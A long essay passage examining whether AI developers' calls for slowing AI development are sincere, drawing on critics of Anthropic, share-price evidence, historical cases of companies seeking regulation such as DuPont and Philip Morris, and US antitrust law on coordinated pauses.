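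On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving rules, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed too. Three years earlier, Amodei had signed the center's own statement on the risk of extinction.

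The signatories agreed about Anthropic despite disagreeing about AI. Nate Soares thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon is a leading advocate of building it faster. Their signatures are therefore poor evidence about how dangerous AI is. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company.

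Critics' accusations against Anthropic vary in strength. The company is plainly racing. Amodei defends its lead by arguing that a leading company has more power to get others to adopt good practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He also confirms that a reputation for safety attracts staff. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. This may spread good practice, but it also means that Anthropic gives up less through restraint than it appears to.

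It is unfair to say that Anthropic made the February change "quietly", since the company announced and explained it. The accusation of self-serving lobbying fits the leaked draft bill better than Amodei's November proposals, which would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals and let states pass stricter laws in most areas.

In Yandle's story, Baptists support a law on moral grounds and bootleggers support it for profit. Here, some of the people most worried about AI suspect Anthropic of acting like the bootleggers and have turned against it. Anthropic can still ask for a slowdown, but officials will hear these critics tell them not to trust it.

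### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing (Nitzberg, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, 2026), gaining 11.4% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal*, 2026). A critic could conclude that investors expected the proposed federal rules to hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. If so, the essay was a poor signal of real alarm, because a company sacrifices nothing by issuing a warning that enriches its owners.

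One day's trading is weak evidence for this. The shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to show how much they normally move. Investors may have liked the publicity, expected Congress to ignore the proposal, or reacted to unrelated news.

A better test would look at many days on which a binding rule became more or less likely, and include competitors' shares. If investors expect a rule to raise rivals' costs, Alphabet's and Meta's shares should do worse than the market on days when the prospect of the rule makes Anthropic's do better. Even that result would show only that Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate the danger.

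### Why a sincere company might carry on

The companies' main reply to their critics is that stopping alone would let a competitor take the lead. In its policy, Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that a responsible company could no longer do safety research. Felstead quotes Anthropic's June argument that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion the world needs.

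The argument is sound about speed, since a leading company that stops alone delays the most advanced AI by no more than its lead. Whether the world becomes less safe depends on whether that company was more careful than the others. Felstead points out that every lab may believe it is more careful than the rest, and they can't all be right.

Carrying on is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is sincere. If 90 percent of sincere companies and all insincere ones would carry on in such a race, seeing the company carry on should lower the official's estimate only to 47 percent.

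But a worried company can make other sacrifices without giving up its lead, such as sharing the technology its rivals would need to comply. In Denicolò's example, the leader profits from the rule only because it is better at using the clean technology. If it shares that technology, the rule cuts its profit from 100 to 77, and it no longer has a selfish reason to ask for the rule. An AI developer could similarly give competitors its classifiers and monitoring tools, as long as these didn't also help them build more capable models.

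A developer could also deposit money, say $5 billion, with an independent trustee and forfeit it if evaluators found that the developer had broken its own waiting period. A company that meant to keep its promise would expect to lose little, while one that planned to cheat would expect to lose $2.5 billion if evaluators caught half of all violations. California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to deter a frontier developer from making a promise it doesn't intend to keep.

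## Earlier industries in which a company asked to be regulated

Telephone, food, chemical, tobacco and internet companies have all asked governments for rules that would bind their rivals as well as themselves. Most eventually got a law, and most of those laws covered their competitors. Only one of the laws shut down a major line of production, and the company that had asked for it had a more expensive replacement to sell.

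### AT&T and the telephone monopoly

AT&T's original patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies entered the business. Annual growth in the number of telephones rose from about 6 percent to about 20 percent, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013). By 1907 AT&T had only about half the market. Its bankers took control and made Theodore Vail president.

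Vail wanted a single national telephone system. He bought competitors or divided territory with them, and he offered regulation to the public as a replacement for competition. AT&T dropped its opposition to government oversight and accepted control of its rates. In a later annual report, which the newspaper article *For Public Control* quotes, Vail wrote that regulation by permanent commissions "has come and come to stay". He thought such regulation was incompatible with real competition, which he described as industrial warfare that the public would eventually pay for.

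The independents had the most to lose, although many sold their companies on good terms. Business customers often supported Vail because they were tired of paying for two telephones. By 1919, commissions in 45 states set telephone rates. In 1921, 14 years after Vail took over, Congress allowed competing telephone companies to merge with federal approval. AT&T's market share reached 80 percent by 1934.

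The commissions also controlled who could enter the business. Ohio's commission refused to let a new company serve the village of New Washington, even though the company offered lower rates and had the village government's support. A company that asks for price regulation may value this protection from competitors much more than it minds the price limits.

AT&T expanded more slowly in these years. The value of its lines and equipment grew by about 17 percent a year between 1898 and 1907, but by 8 percent a year over the next five years. The financial panic of 1907 was one reason, so regulation can't explain the whole slowdown. AT&T was also late to adopt new technology. It began installing automatic switches in the 1920s, although an independent company in Los Angeles was using them by 1916.

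Vail may not deserve most of the credit for the monopoly. Janson and Yoo give much of it to Albert Burleson, the wartime postmaster general, who ran the country's telephones for a year from July 1918 and deliberately merged competing systems. In their account, Burleson had his own reasons for wanting a monopoly and did much of what Vail had been asking for. They also think an antitrust settlement AT&T had accepted in 1913 restrained the company more than historians usually assume.

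### Heinz and the preservative it had stopped using

Members of Congress began proposing national food laws in 1879, and well over a hundred bills failed. The ketchup and pickle maker H. J. Heinz was one of the few large food companies to support a law, and sent the founder's son to lobby President Theodore Roosevelt. Heinz already sold expensive food on its reputation for purity. A law would make shoppers trust packaged food more and hurt competitors that sold cheap, adulterated products.

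Makers of patent medicines, blended whiskey and chemically preserved food opposed the bill. In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's meatpackers that disgusted the public. Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act on 30 June. Heinz's support helped to show that an honest manufacturer could operate under the law, but the bill was already before Congress, and the scandal gave it far more momentum than one company could.

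The Act banned adulterated and mislabelled food without settling which preservatives were harmful. Heinz had worked out how to make ketchup without benzoate of soda, a common preservative, by using riper tomatoes and more vinegar and sugar. Harvey Wiley, the government's chief food chemist, wanted to ban benzoate, and Heinz supported him. Competitors that relied on benzoate said it was safe. Roosevelt appointed a board of scientists, which sided with the competitors in January 1909. That March the government let companies keep using benzoate if they declared it on the label.

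Heinz lost the argument over regulation, and benzoate is still legal in American food, but the company won customers anyway. It advertised its ketchup as free of benzoate while its rivals had to list the preservative on their bottles, and many of them stopped using it over the next few years.

Compulsory disclosure by AI developers is likely to create much weaker market pressure than it did in Heinz's case, even if one developer has unusually good safeguards. People who were worried about benzoate could protect themselves by buying Heinz, but choosing a safer model doesn't protect a customer who is worried that another company's AI will escape its developer's control.

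### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it lacked the authority, as Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* recounts. Around the same time, Philip Morris began to support a law that would give the FDA that authority. It was the only major tobacco company to do so, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

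Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, while its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, sold 28 percent. Limits on advertising do the least harm to the best-known brand. *Thank You for Regulating* (2009) cites a tobacco expert, Alan Blum, who told a Senate hearing in 2007 that the bill could be renamed the "Marlboro Protection Act". Philip Morris's competitors made the same complaint.

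The company also wanted a better reputation. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone of the University of California, San Francisco, studied its internal documents and concluded that its support for regulation was part of a broad effort to look socially responsible. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation enhance its image* (2005) reports that, in the company's own market research, 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would suggest that cigarettes can be safe. The documents, which became available mainly because of lawsuits, are much better evidence of a motive than a critic's suspicion, but nobody has comparable documents from the AI companies.

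Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, circulated summaries of the bill to members of Congress before Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman introduced it on 15 February 2007, according to SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* calculates that Altria had spent $83 million on lobbying since 2003, out of $155 million for the whole tobacco industry. Some of that money went to other issues, but the bill's main corporate supporter clearly had more to spend than its opponents did.

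President Obama signed the law in June 2009, nine years after the Supreme Court's decision. He presented it as a victory over the tobacco companies. An Altria spokesman told The Washington Times (2009), "It's important to remember we supported this."

The law covered every tobacco company, but cigarettes already on sale on 15 February 2007 could stay on the market, while later ones needed the FDA's permission. The FDA made its first decisions on new cigarettes in June 2013, when it allowed two and rejected four. The law therefore slowed the introduction of new cigarettes while existing brands such as Marlboro stayed on sale. A testing law for AI could have the same effect if it exempted models already on the market.

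Smoking continued to decline after 2009, as it had for decades, and a large rise in the federal cigarette tax that April makes the law's effect hard to measure. Some parts of the law were delayed far longer than its supporters expected. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts how the FDA proposed graphic warnings in 2011, lost in court in 2012, and issued new ones in 2020, which litigation was still delaying in December 2022. Philip Morris, which had supported the law, sued over the 2020 warnings too.

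Most public health experts supported the law, but Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation*, argued that it let the industry repair its image by calling its products "FDA regulated". They thought earlier compromises with tobacco companies had brought short-term gains but hindered long-term progress. But the law also let states and cities restrict tobacco advertising more than before, which a federal ceiling on such restrictions would not have allowed.

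### Facebook's campaign for internet rules

In March 2019, a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook users' data, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Facebook already had to follow. The company later paid for advertisements asking Congress to update internet laws.

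Facebook stood to gain from regulation. If governments decided what people could post, they would share the blame for unpopular decisions. The rules would also cost Facebook less than they would cost its smaller competitors. In 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that websites should keep their legal protection from lawsuits over users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing illegal content. Facebook had already built such systems and said it had about 35,000 people working on safety and security. Smaller companies and digital rights groups objected that the proposal would entrench Facebook.

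By the end of 2025 Congress had passed neither a general privacy law nor the change Zuckerberg wanted, although many Americans favoured stricter rules and members of Congress had introduced plenty of bills. Both parties could agree that Facebook needed regulating, but Democrats mostly wanted platforms to remove more content, while Republicans wanted them to remove less.

The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, three and a half years after Zuckerberg's appeal. It also binds Facebook's large competitors, but the European Commission had its own reasons for wanting the law. When Zuckerberg visited Brussels with proposals in February 2020, the commissioner responsible, Thierry Breton, said that companies would have to adapt to Europe, not the other way round. Like Altman, Zuckerberg changed his mind about regulation when the politics changed. In January 2025 he promised to work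 with President Trump against foreign governments that he accused of censoring American companies.

The GDPR, the privacy law that Facebook wanted other countries to copy, seems to have slowed innovation. The economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of apps to leave, while the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the missing apps may have been ones that misused people's data. But the law appears to have discouraged small developers while Facebook continued to grow, so a rule that slows an industry may not slow its leaders.

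### DuPont and the end of CFCs

The chemical company DuPont gave up making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and clean electronics. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of the American capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were rising into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

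DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, but it also asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence and warned that restrictions would damage an $8 billion industry. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978 anyway. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban, while European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

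In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit on CFC production. A year later, 23 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production of certain CFCs by 1998, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production by 2000.

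DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company acted in its economic interest, because it expected to make more money from substitutes. The sequence of events gives some support to each explanation.

| Date | Evidence about ozone | Rules and substitutes | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | National Academy of Sciences forecasts a 16% loss | The EPA proposes wider US limits; substitutes exist but cost too much | Opposes the limits |
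| Early 1980s | Forecasts fall to 2–4% | The Reagan administration has little interest in new limits | Stops funding research on substitutes |
| September 1986 | Scientists have found a hole over Antarctica but dispute its cause | New US limits look likely; treaty talks are under way | Supports a global limit |
| 4 March 1988 | No new official assessment | The treaty requires a 50% cut | Refuses to stop production |
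| 24 March 1988 | A scientific panel has just reported losses of 1.7–3% over the Northern Hemisphere | No change | Announces a full phaseout |

The final reversal is the best evidence for DuPont's account. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the science did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that included one from DuPont, published its findings on 15 March, and DuPont announced the phaseout nine days later. Its substitutes can't have become much more profitable in the 20 days after the letter, but the evidence had changed a great deal. A DuPont manager, Dwight Bedsole, later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week.

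Bedsole may be right about that week but wrong about the company's motives. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had decided in 1986 that its commercial future lay in substitutes, so by 1988 it had little reason to discuss the money again. One of its vice-presidents also argued that if DuPont did not announce a phaseout first, a competitor would and would get the credit.

CFCs had become a poor business. Inflation-adjusted prices had not risen for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers big discounts. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. If DuPont replaced 100 units of CFCs sold at $1 each with only 40 units of a substitute at $5 each, its revenue would double from $100 to $200. Profit might not double, because the substitutes cost more to make, but fewer competitors would be able to make them. Customers would accept the higher price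 because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

But nobody would buy a more expensive chemical while the cheap one was available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market" (measured by weight). Two decades later, a DuPont manager said that companies in this industry make their money at the beginning and end of a product's life, according to *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

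Substitutes can't fully explain DuPont's change of position either. The company had identified several by the late 1970s, and in 1980 it patented a way to make one of the most important. Yet it opposed regulation that year and then stopped funding research on them. The evidence alone doesn't explain the timing, because the forecasts were much worse in 1980 than in the years just before DuPont changed sides.

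Who would have to obey the rule had also changed by 1986. The EPA's 1980 proposal would have restricted American producers but not European ones. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, then sued the EPA and won a settlement that required a decision on US production by 1986. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Reagan administration knew that American companies would be at a disadvantage without a treaty. DuPont could therefore expect either a strict rule for Americans alone or a milder rule for everyone. It supported the treaty once US officials had assured it that European producers would gain no advantage.

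In the payoff table at the start, this is the difference between a penalty on company A alone and a penalty on both companies. DuPont began asking for a penalty on everyone when a penalty on itself alone became likely. If AI developers behave as DuPont did, a credible threat of strict American rules could do more than persuasion to win their support for an international agreement. But the threat has to come from someone other than the developers, since DuPont did not create the threat it faced and had spent years resisting it.

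DuPont got much of what it wanted from the treaty, but it couldn't control later laws or what its customers did. Congress taxed CFCs in 1989, which took some of the profit from rising prices. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, so they never bought the substitute DuPont had planned for them. In 1990 Congress also limited some of the substitutes because they still damaged ozone somewhat. By 1991 DuPont was encouraging the EPA to speed up the CFC phaseout, and President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline up to the end of 1995.

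This is the only one of the five cases in which a company's request helped end production of something valuable. But the treaty redirected innovation instead of slowing it, because chemical companies had to develop replacements quickly.

### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

The closest precedent for a pause in AI development came from scientists. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put off the experiment.

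In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would make bacteria resistant to new antibiotics or able to produce new toxins, and experiments that would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and had as much to gain from it as anyone. No company was involved, because no industry existed yet.

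Scientists appear to have observed the pause almost universally. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions, stricter for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments should still not be done. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

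The guidelines applied only to federally funded research. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a company using its own money had no legal duty to follow them. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills that would have extended controls to private research. None passed, partly because scientists who had supported the pause lobbied against legislation, and partly because the feared accidents had not happened. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass an ordinance that covered every laboratory in the city.

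The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how such a gap can matter. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to use natural human genes, which required the highest level of containment. In 1978 the group had to take its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, where contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, used DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which the guidelines restricted much less. It announced success that September. The guidelines did not legally bind Genentech, but its choice of method probably helped it more.

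The pause delayed some experiments by months and others by several years, but it did not hold back the technology for long. Researchers produced insulin in bacteria only four years after Berg's letter. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 as researchers learned that most of the work was safer than they had feared.

Berg and his colleagues, like the bird flu researchers in 2012, belonged to a small field that relied on public money. They asked for a pause before the most worrying experiments had become routine, whereas AI companies asked for pacing after building a large industry on the technology.

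### What the successful requests had in common

| Who asked | Main opponents | From request to rule | Did it bind rivals? | Did output or innovation slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Independent telephone companies | 14 years to the federal merger law; many state rules came sooner | Yes, and it kept new ones out | Expansion slowed, partly for other reasons |
| Heinz | Makers of patent medicines, blended whiskey and preserved food | Months after its main lobbying; 27 years after the first bill | Yes, but without a benzoate ban | No clear sign |
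| DuPont | European producers, at first | 1 year to the treaty | Yes | CFC production ended; work on substitutes sped up |
| Philip Morris | Other tobacco companies | About 9 years | Yes | Fewer new cigarettes |
| Facebook | Smaller platforms and digital rights groups | 3.5 years in the EU; no US law by the end of 2025 | Yes, in the EU | No clear sign from the 2022 law |
| DNA researchers | Some fellow scientists | 2 years to the guidelines | Only those with federal funding | Some experiments waited months or years |

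In the four clear successes, the public already wanted something done, so the companies did not have to create the demand. Telephone users resented paying for two services, shoppers feared adulterated food, and voters worried about ozone and smoking.

Each company could also survive under the rule, and usually expected to profit from it. AT&T got a monopoly, Heinz already sold pure food, DuPont had substitutes for CFCs, and Philip Morris had the leading cigarette brand, Marlboro. These gains came largely from raising rivals' costs or keeping rivals out. But DuPont's European competitors could eventually profit from the same substitutes, which made the treaty much easier to agree on.

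Finally, lawmakers or regulators were already working on a rule when each company backed one. States were setting up commissions when Vail endorsed them, Heinz supported a bill that Congress had debated for years, and DuPont joined treaty talks that governments had begun. Philip Morris spent longer working for its law, but the FDA had tried to regulate tobacco before the company supported the idea.

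These three conditions are not enough. Facebook had all of them in the United States and still failed, because supporters of regulation disagreed about what the rules should do. Supporters of AI regulation are similarly divided. People who fear job losses, cyberattacks or extinction may all tell a pollster that they want AI regulated, but only some of them want to limit how fast companies train new models.

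A company that backs a bill late may also get too much credit for it. If the bill already has a 60 percent chance of passing and the company's support raises that to 70 percent, the bill would probably have passed anyway. But historians will find the company's name in the records and may conclude that its support was decisive.

### The requests that nobody remembers

These cases, like Mattel's recall and Facebook's Libra project, are famous because something happened. Suppose 100 companies ask for regulation and ten get a law. If historians write about eight of the successes and five of the 90 failures, a reader will find 13 cases and conclude that companies succeed 62 percent of the time, when the real figure is 10 percent.

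The bias also affects the list of shared conditions. Perhaps most of the forgotten failures had public support and a bill in Congress too. To find out, a researcher could list every company that asked for a binding rule in, say, ten years of congressional testimony and trace what happened to each request. That list would include Altman's 2023 licensing proposal and many requests that no newspaper reported. Until someone does this, the history can show how a company's request might succeed, but it is little help in estimating the odds.

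### Where AI differs

DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a frontier developer that slows down has no obvious substitute to sell. It could sell its existing models for longer, but it and its investors expect the next model to be worth more. Safer AI would be the nearest equivalent to DuPont's new chemicals if a law forced customers to prefer it. A rule that blocks models with weak safeguards, which Amodei prefers, would come closer to creating a market for safer AI than a limit on computing power would.

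Most of the older rules were also about products or prices. Officials could measure how much CFC a factory made, and chemical companies were already reporting their production. Nobody has a comparable measure of AI progress. The DNA guidelines did regulate research itself, but they named particular experiments, and limiting the general improvement of a technology would be much harder.

Scientists outside the industry found the most important evidence that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland worked at a university, and British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont could dispute their findings but couldn't keep them secret. Much of the evidence about the most advanced AI comes from companies that decide what to disclose, so officials have less independent evidence to rely on when they doubt a company's motives.

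The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones pay to phase them out. An agreement on AI could restrict chip sales in a similar way, since frontier developers everywhere need chips. But a trade restriction encourages a country to join only if joining ends the restriction. The United States already limits chip sales to China for other reasons, so it would have to offer to relax those limits in return for a slowdown it could verify. Many supporters of export controls would oppose that.

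The biggest difference between these cases and AI may be how much time regulators have. The treaty DuPont wanted came only a year after the company asked for it, but 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The law Heinz supported passed 27 years after the first bill, and Philip Morris waited nine years for the law it requested. If AI advances as fast as Amodei forecast in June, a law that took as long as the one Philip Morris requested would arrive long after the development it was meant to slow.

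## Antitrust law: asking government versus agreeing with rivals

Companies could agree among themselves to slow down instead of waiting years for a law, but in the United States that agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", which can include agreements between competitors to produce less or to improve their products more slowly. The law does allow competitors to jointly ask the government to slow them all down, even if they expect to profit from the slowdown.

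| What developers do | Have they agreed to slow? | Does the right to petition protect them? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asks Congress for a slowdown law | No | Yes | Very low |
| Several ask Congress together | No, only to ask | Yes, for the request itself | Low, if they agree on nothing else |
| Several stop training until Congress acts | Yes | Probably not | High |
| One says publicly that it will slow if the others do | Not unless the others accept | Only as far as it is addressing the government | Depends on the wording and the response |

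### Agreeing to slow

Section 1 applies only when at least two parties agree, so it doesn't cover a developer that postpones its next model on its own. It is also generally lawful for rivals to each decide separately to wait.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. In a coordinated pause, competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead warns that a court might condemn it without considering how dangerous AI is.

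Safety might not be an accepted defence under the rule of reason either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, because it thought cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, so engineers who disagreed had to persuade Congress. Felstead thinks AI developers might get a more sympathetic hearing, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product, but no court has ruled on that argument.

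The US government has treated an agreement about the pace of innovation as an antitrust violation before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt and promised not to make such agreements. They were accused of holding back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would hold back one they consider dangerous. A judge might find that difference important, but it concerns the companies' reasons, which are irrelevant if the agreement is illegal per se.

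The antitrust risk also depends on how the companies design a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and greatest if the companies sign a formal pact. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend than a pact, although one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.

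Rivals can trust a pause only if it has clear commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, but these features also prove that the companies made an agreement. The pact most likely to solve the prisoner's dilemma is therefore the easiest to attack in court. In the payoff table at the start, slowing together is worth only 1 more to each company than racing, so a private agreement would be worse than racing if its expected legal cost to each company exceeded 1.

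### Asking government together

Petitioning immunity, also called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after two Supreme Court cases, protects joint requests to government. In the first case, from 1961, a group of railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against long-distance trucking. The firm disguised some of its material as coming from independent groups. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks, and the truckers sued. The Court ruled for the railroads because the Sherman Act does not forbid people from seeking laws, even laws that would ruin their competitors.

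In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a union and several large coal companies had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to a federal power agency. Small mines could not afford it. The Supreme Court held that the lobbying was lawful even though it was plainly meant to raise rivals' costs.

Both a lone request and a joint petition for an AI slowdown fit these cases well. Anthropic could ask Congress for a waiting period that it expected to hurt Meta more than itself, and OpenAI could sign the same letter. If Congress passed the law, Meta could not sue either company for its lost profits.

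The immunity covers little beyond the request to government. The lawyers Steren and Wagner advise competitors to agree on ground rules before discussing a petition, to consider having an antitrust lawyer present, and to let anyone stop a conversation that strays. Two developers drafting a bill together may discuss how long a compulsory waiting period should last. If they also agree on how long each will wait in the meantime, the immunity does not protect that separate agreement.

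A lawful petition can also be used as evidence. The Court noted in *Pennington* that a judge may let a jury hear about lobbying if it helps show the purpose of other conduct. The employees addressed their July 2026 petition to the government, but subscribers suing the companies now cite its remark about competitive pressure as an early sign of coordination.

The immunity also does not extend to every body that makes rules. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic conduit, which they said was a fire hazard. They packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members who voted to keep plastic out of its model electrical code. Many state and local governments routinely turned that code into law, but the Supreme Court refused in 1988 to treat the association as a government and denied the steel companies immunity. AI developers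 would run a similar risk if they set limits on the speed of development through their own standards body.

### Sham requests and false ones

A company loses its immunity if its petition is a sham, meaning that the company wants to hurt a rival through the government's procedures and doesn't care about the outcome. In a 1972 case, trucking companies had repeatedly opposed their competitors' licence applications, with or without good grounds, to make applying too expensive. In 1993 the Supreme Court added that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable person could expect to win it.

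A developer that asks for a slowdown in order to profit from it isn't engaged in a sham, because it does want the law it is asking for. A developer might be engaged in a sham if it filed baseless objections to every model a rival submitted for government testing, just to delay the releases.

Lower courts disagree about when false statements lose their protection from antitrust law. The Supreme Court protected the railroads' publicity even though it was deceptive, but later said that lies tolerated in politics are not protected before a court or similar body. In 1999 the federal appeals court covering Pennsylvania protected a hospital accused of lying to state health officials to block a new surgery centre, because the officials had investigated for themselves before deciding. The appeals court covering California, where most frontier developers are based, considers the type of proceeding,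 and is more willing to remove protection when officials were applying set rules to a particular case than when they were making policy.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, went further in a case against the oil company Unocal. It accused Unocal of telling California's air regulator that anyone could freely use the company's research on cleaner gasoline, while Unocal was seeking patents on the results. The regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the patents, and Unocal then demanded payment from other refiners. The FTC ruled in 2004 that petitioning immunity did not necessarily cover such deception, even when the agency being deceived was writing a general regulation. Unocal settled the next year, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

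A developer that exaggerated AI's dangers in a speech to Congress would therefore probably be safe from antitrust claims, though other laws punish lying to officials. It would face a much greater antitrust risk if it falsely told the Commerce Department that a competitor's model had a dangerous flaw, and the department took the model offline.

### Stopping work until Congress acts

Developers might try to combine a petition with a pause by announcing that none of them will train a more capable model until Congress passes a safety law. The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*.

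About 100 private lawyers in Washington, DC, regularly defended people who could not afford a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for other work. After lobbying for higher pay without success, about 90 of them stopped taking new cases in September 1983. The courts could not function without them, and in about two weeks the city raised the rate to $35.

The lawyers argued that they had only been petitioning the government, and that better pay would mean better representation for the poor. The Court rejected both arguments. The railroads in the 1961 case had asked for a law that would restrain trade, so any restraint would have come from the government. The lawyers restrained trade themselves, by withholding their services, and used that restraint to obtain a law. The Court treated the boycott as illegal per se, however worthy its purpose.

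A joint pause until Congress acts looks much like the lawyers' boycott, because the companies would withhold new models to put pressure on lawmakers. The companies could reply that the lawyers wanted higher pay, whereas they would be asking for restrictions on themselves. In 1982 the Supreme Court had protected a boycott of white-owned shops by Black residents of Mississippi who were demanding equal rights. It later distinguished the lawyers' case partly because those protesters sought no special economic advantage for themselves.

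AI developers would have trouble arguing that they belong on the protesters' side of that line. A pause would save them billions of dollars in training costs while subscribers kept paying, and a resulting law could protect them from new competitors. They could also make their point without agreeing to pause. Each could stop on its own, or they could all sign a letter to Congress and keep working while they waited for an answer.

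### "We will slow if you do"

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other developers verifiably did so. That statement was not an agreement, because nobody had accepted it. But a company that publicly says what it would do in return for its rivals' restraint may be inviting them to collude.

If the rivals accept, a court can find an agreement even if they never met. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. They largely complied. The Supreme Court held that it was enough for each distributor to know that the plan called for joint action and to take part in it. A public essay similarly lets every developer know what the others have read.

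An invitation that nobody accepts can't break section 1, but it may break other laws. In 1982 the head of American Airlines told the chief executive of its rival Braniff by phone to raise fares by 20 percent, and promised to do the same the next morning. The Braniff executive recorded the call and refused. An appeals court held that the offer could be attempted monopolisation, because the two airlines together dominated the Dallas market.

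The FTC can also treat an unaccepted invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts and had one competitor. On a call with investors, Valassis had announced the price it would charge and said it would resume a price war if the competitor kept pursuing its customers. Such cases have mostly ended in settlements, which carry no damages and leave the law uncertain.

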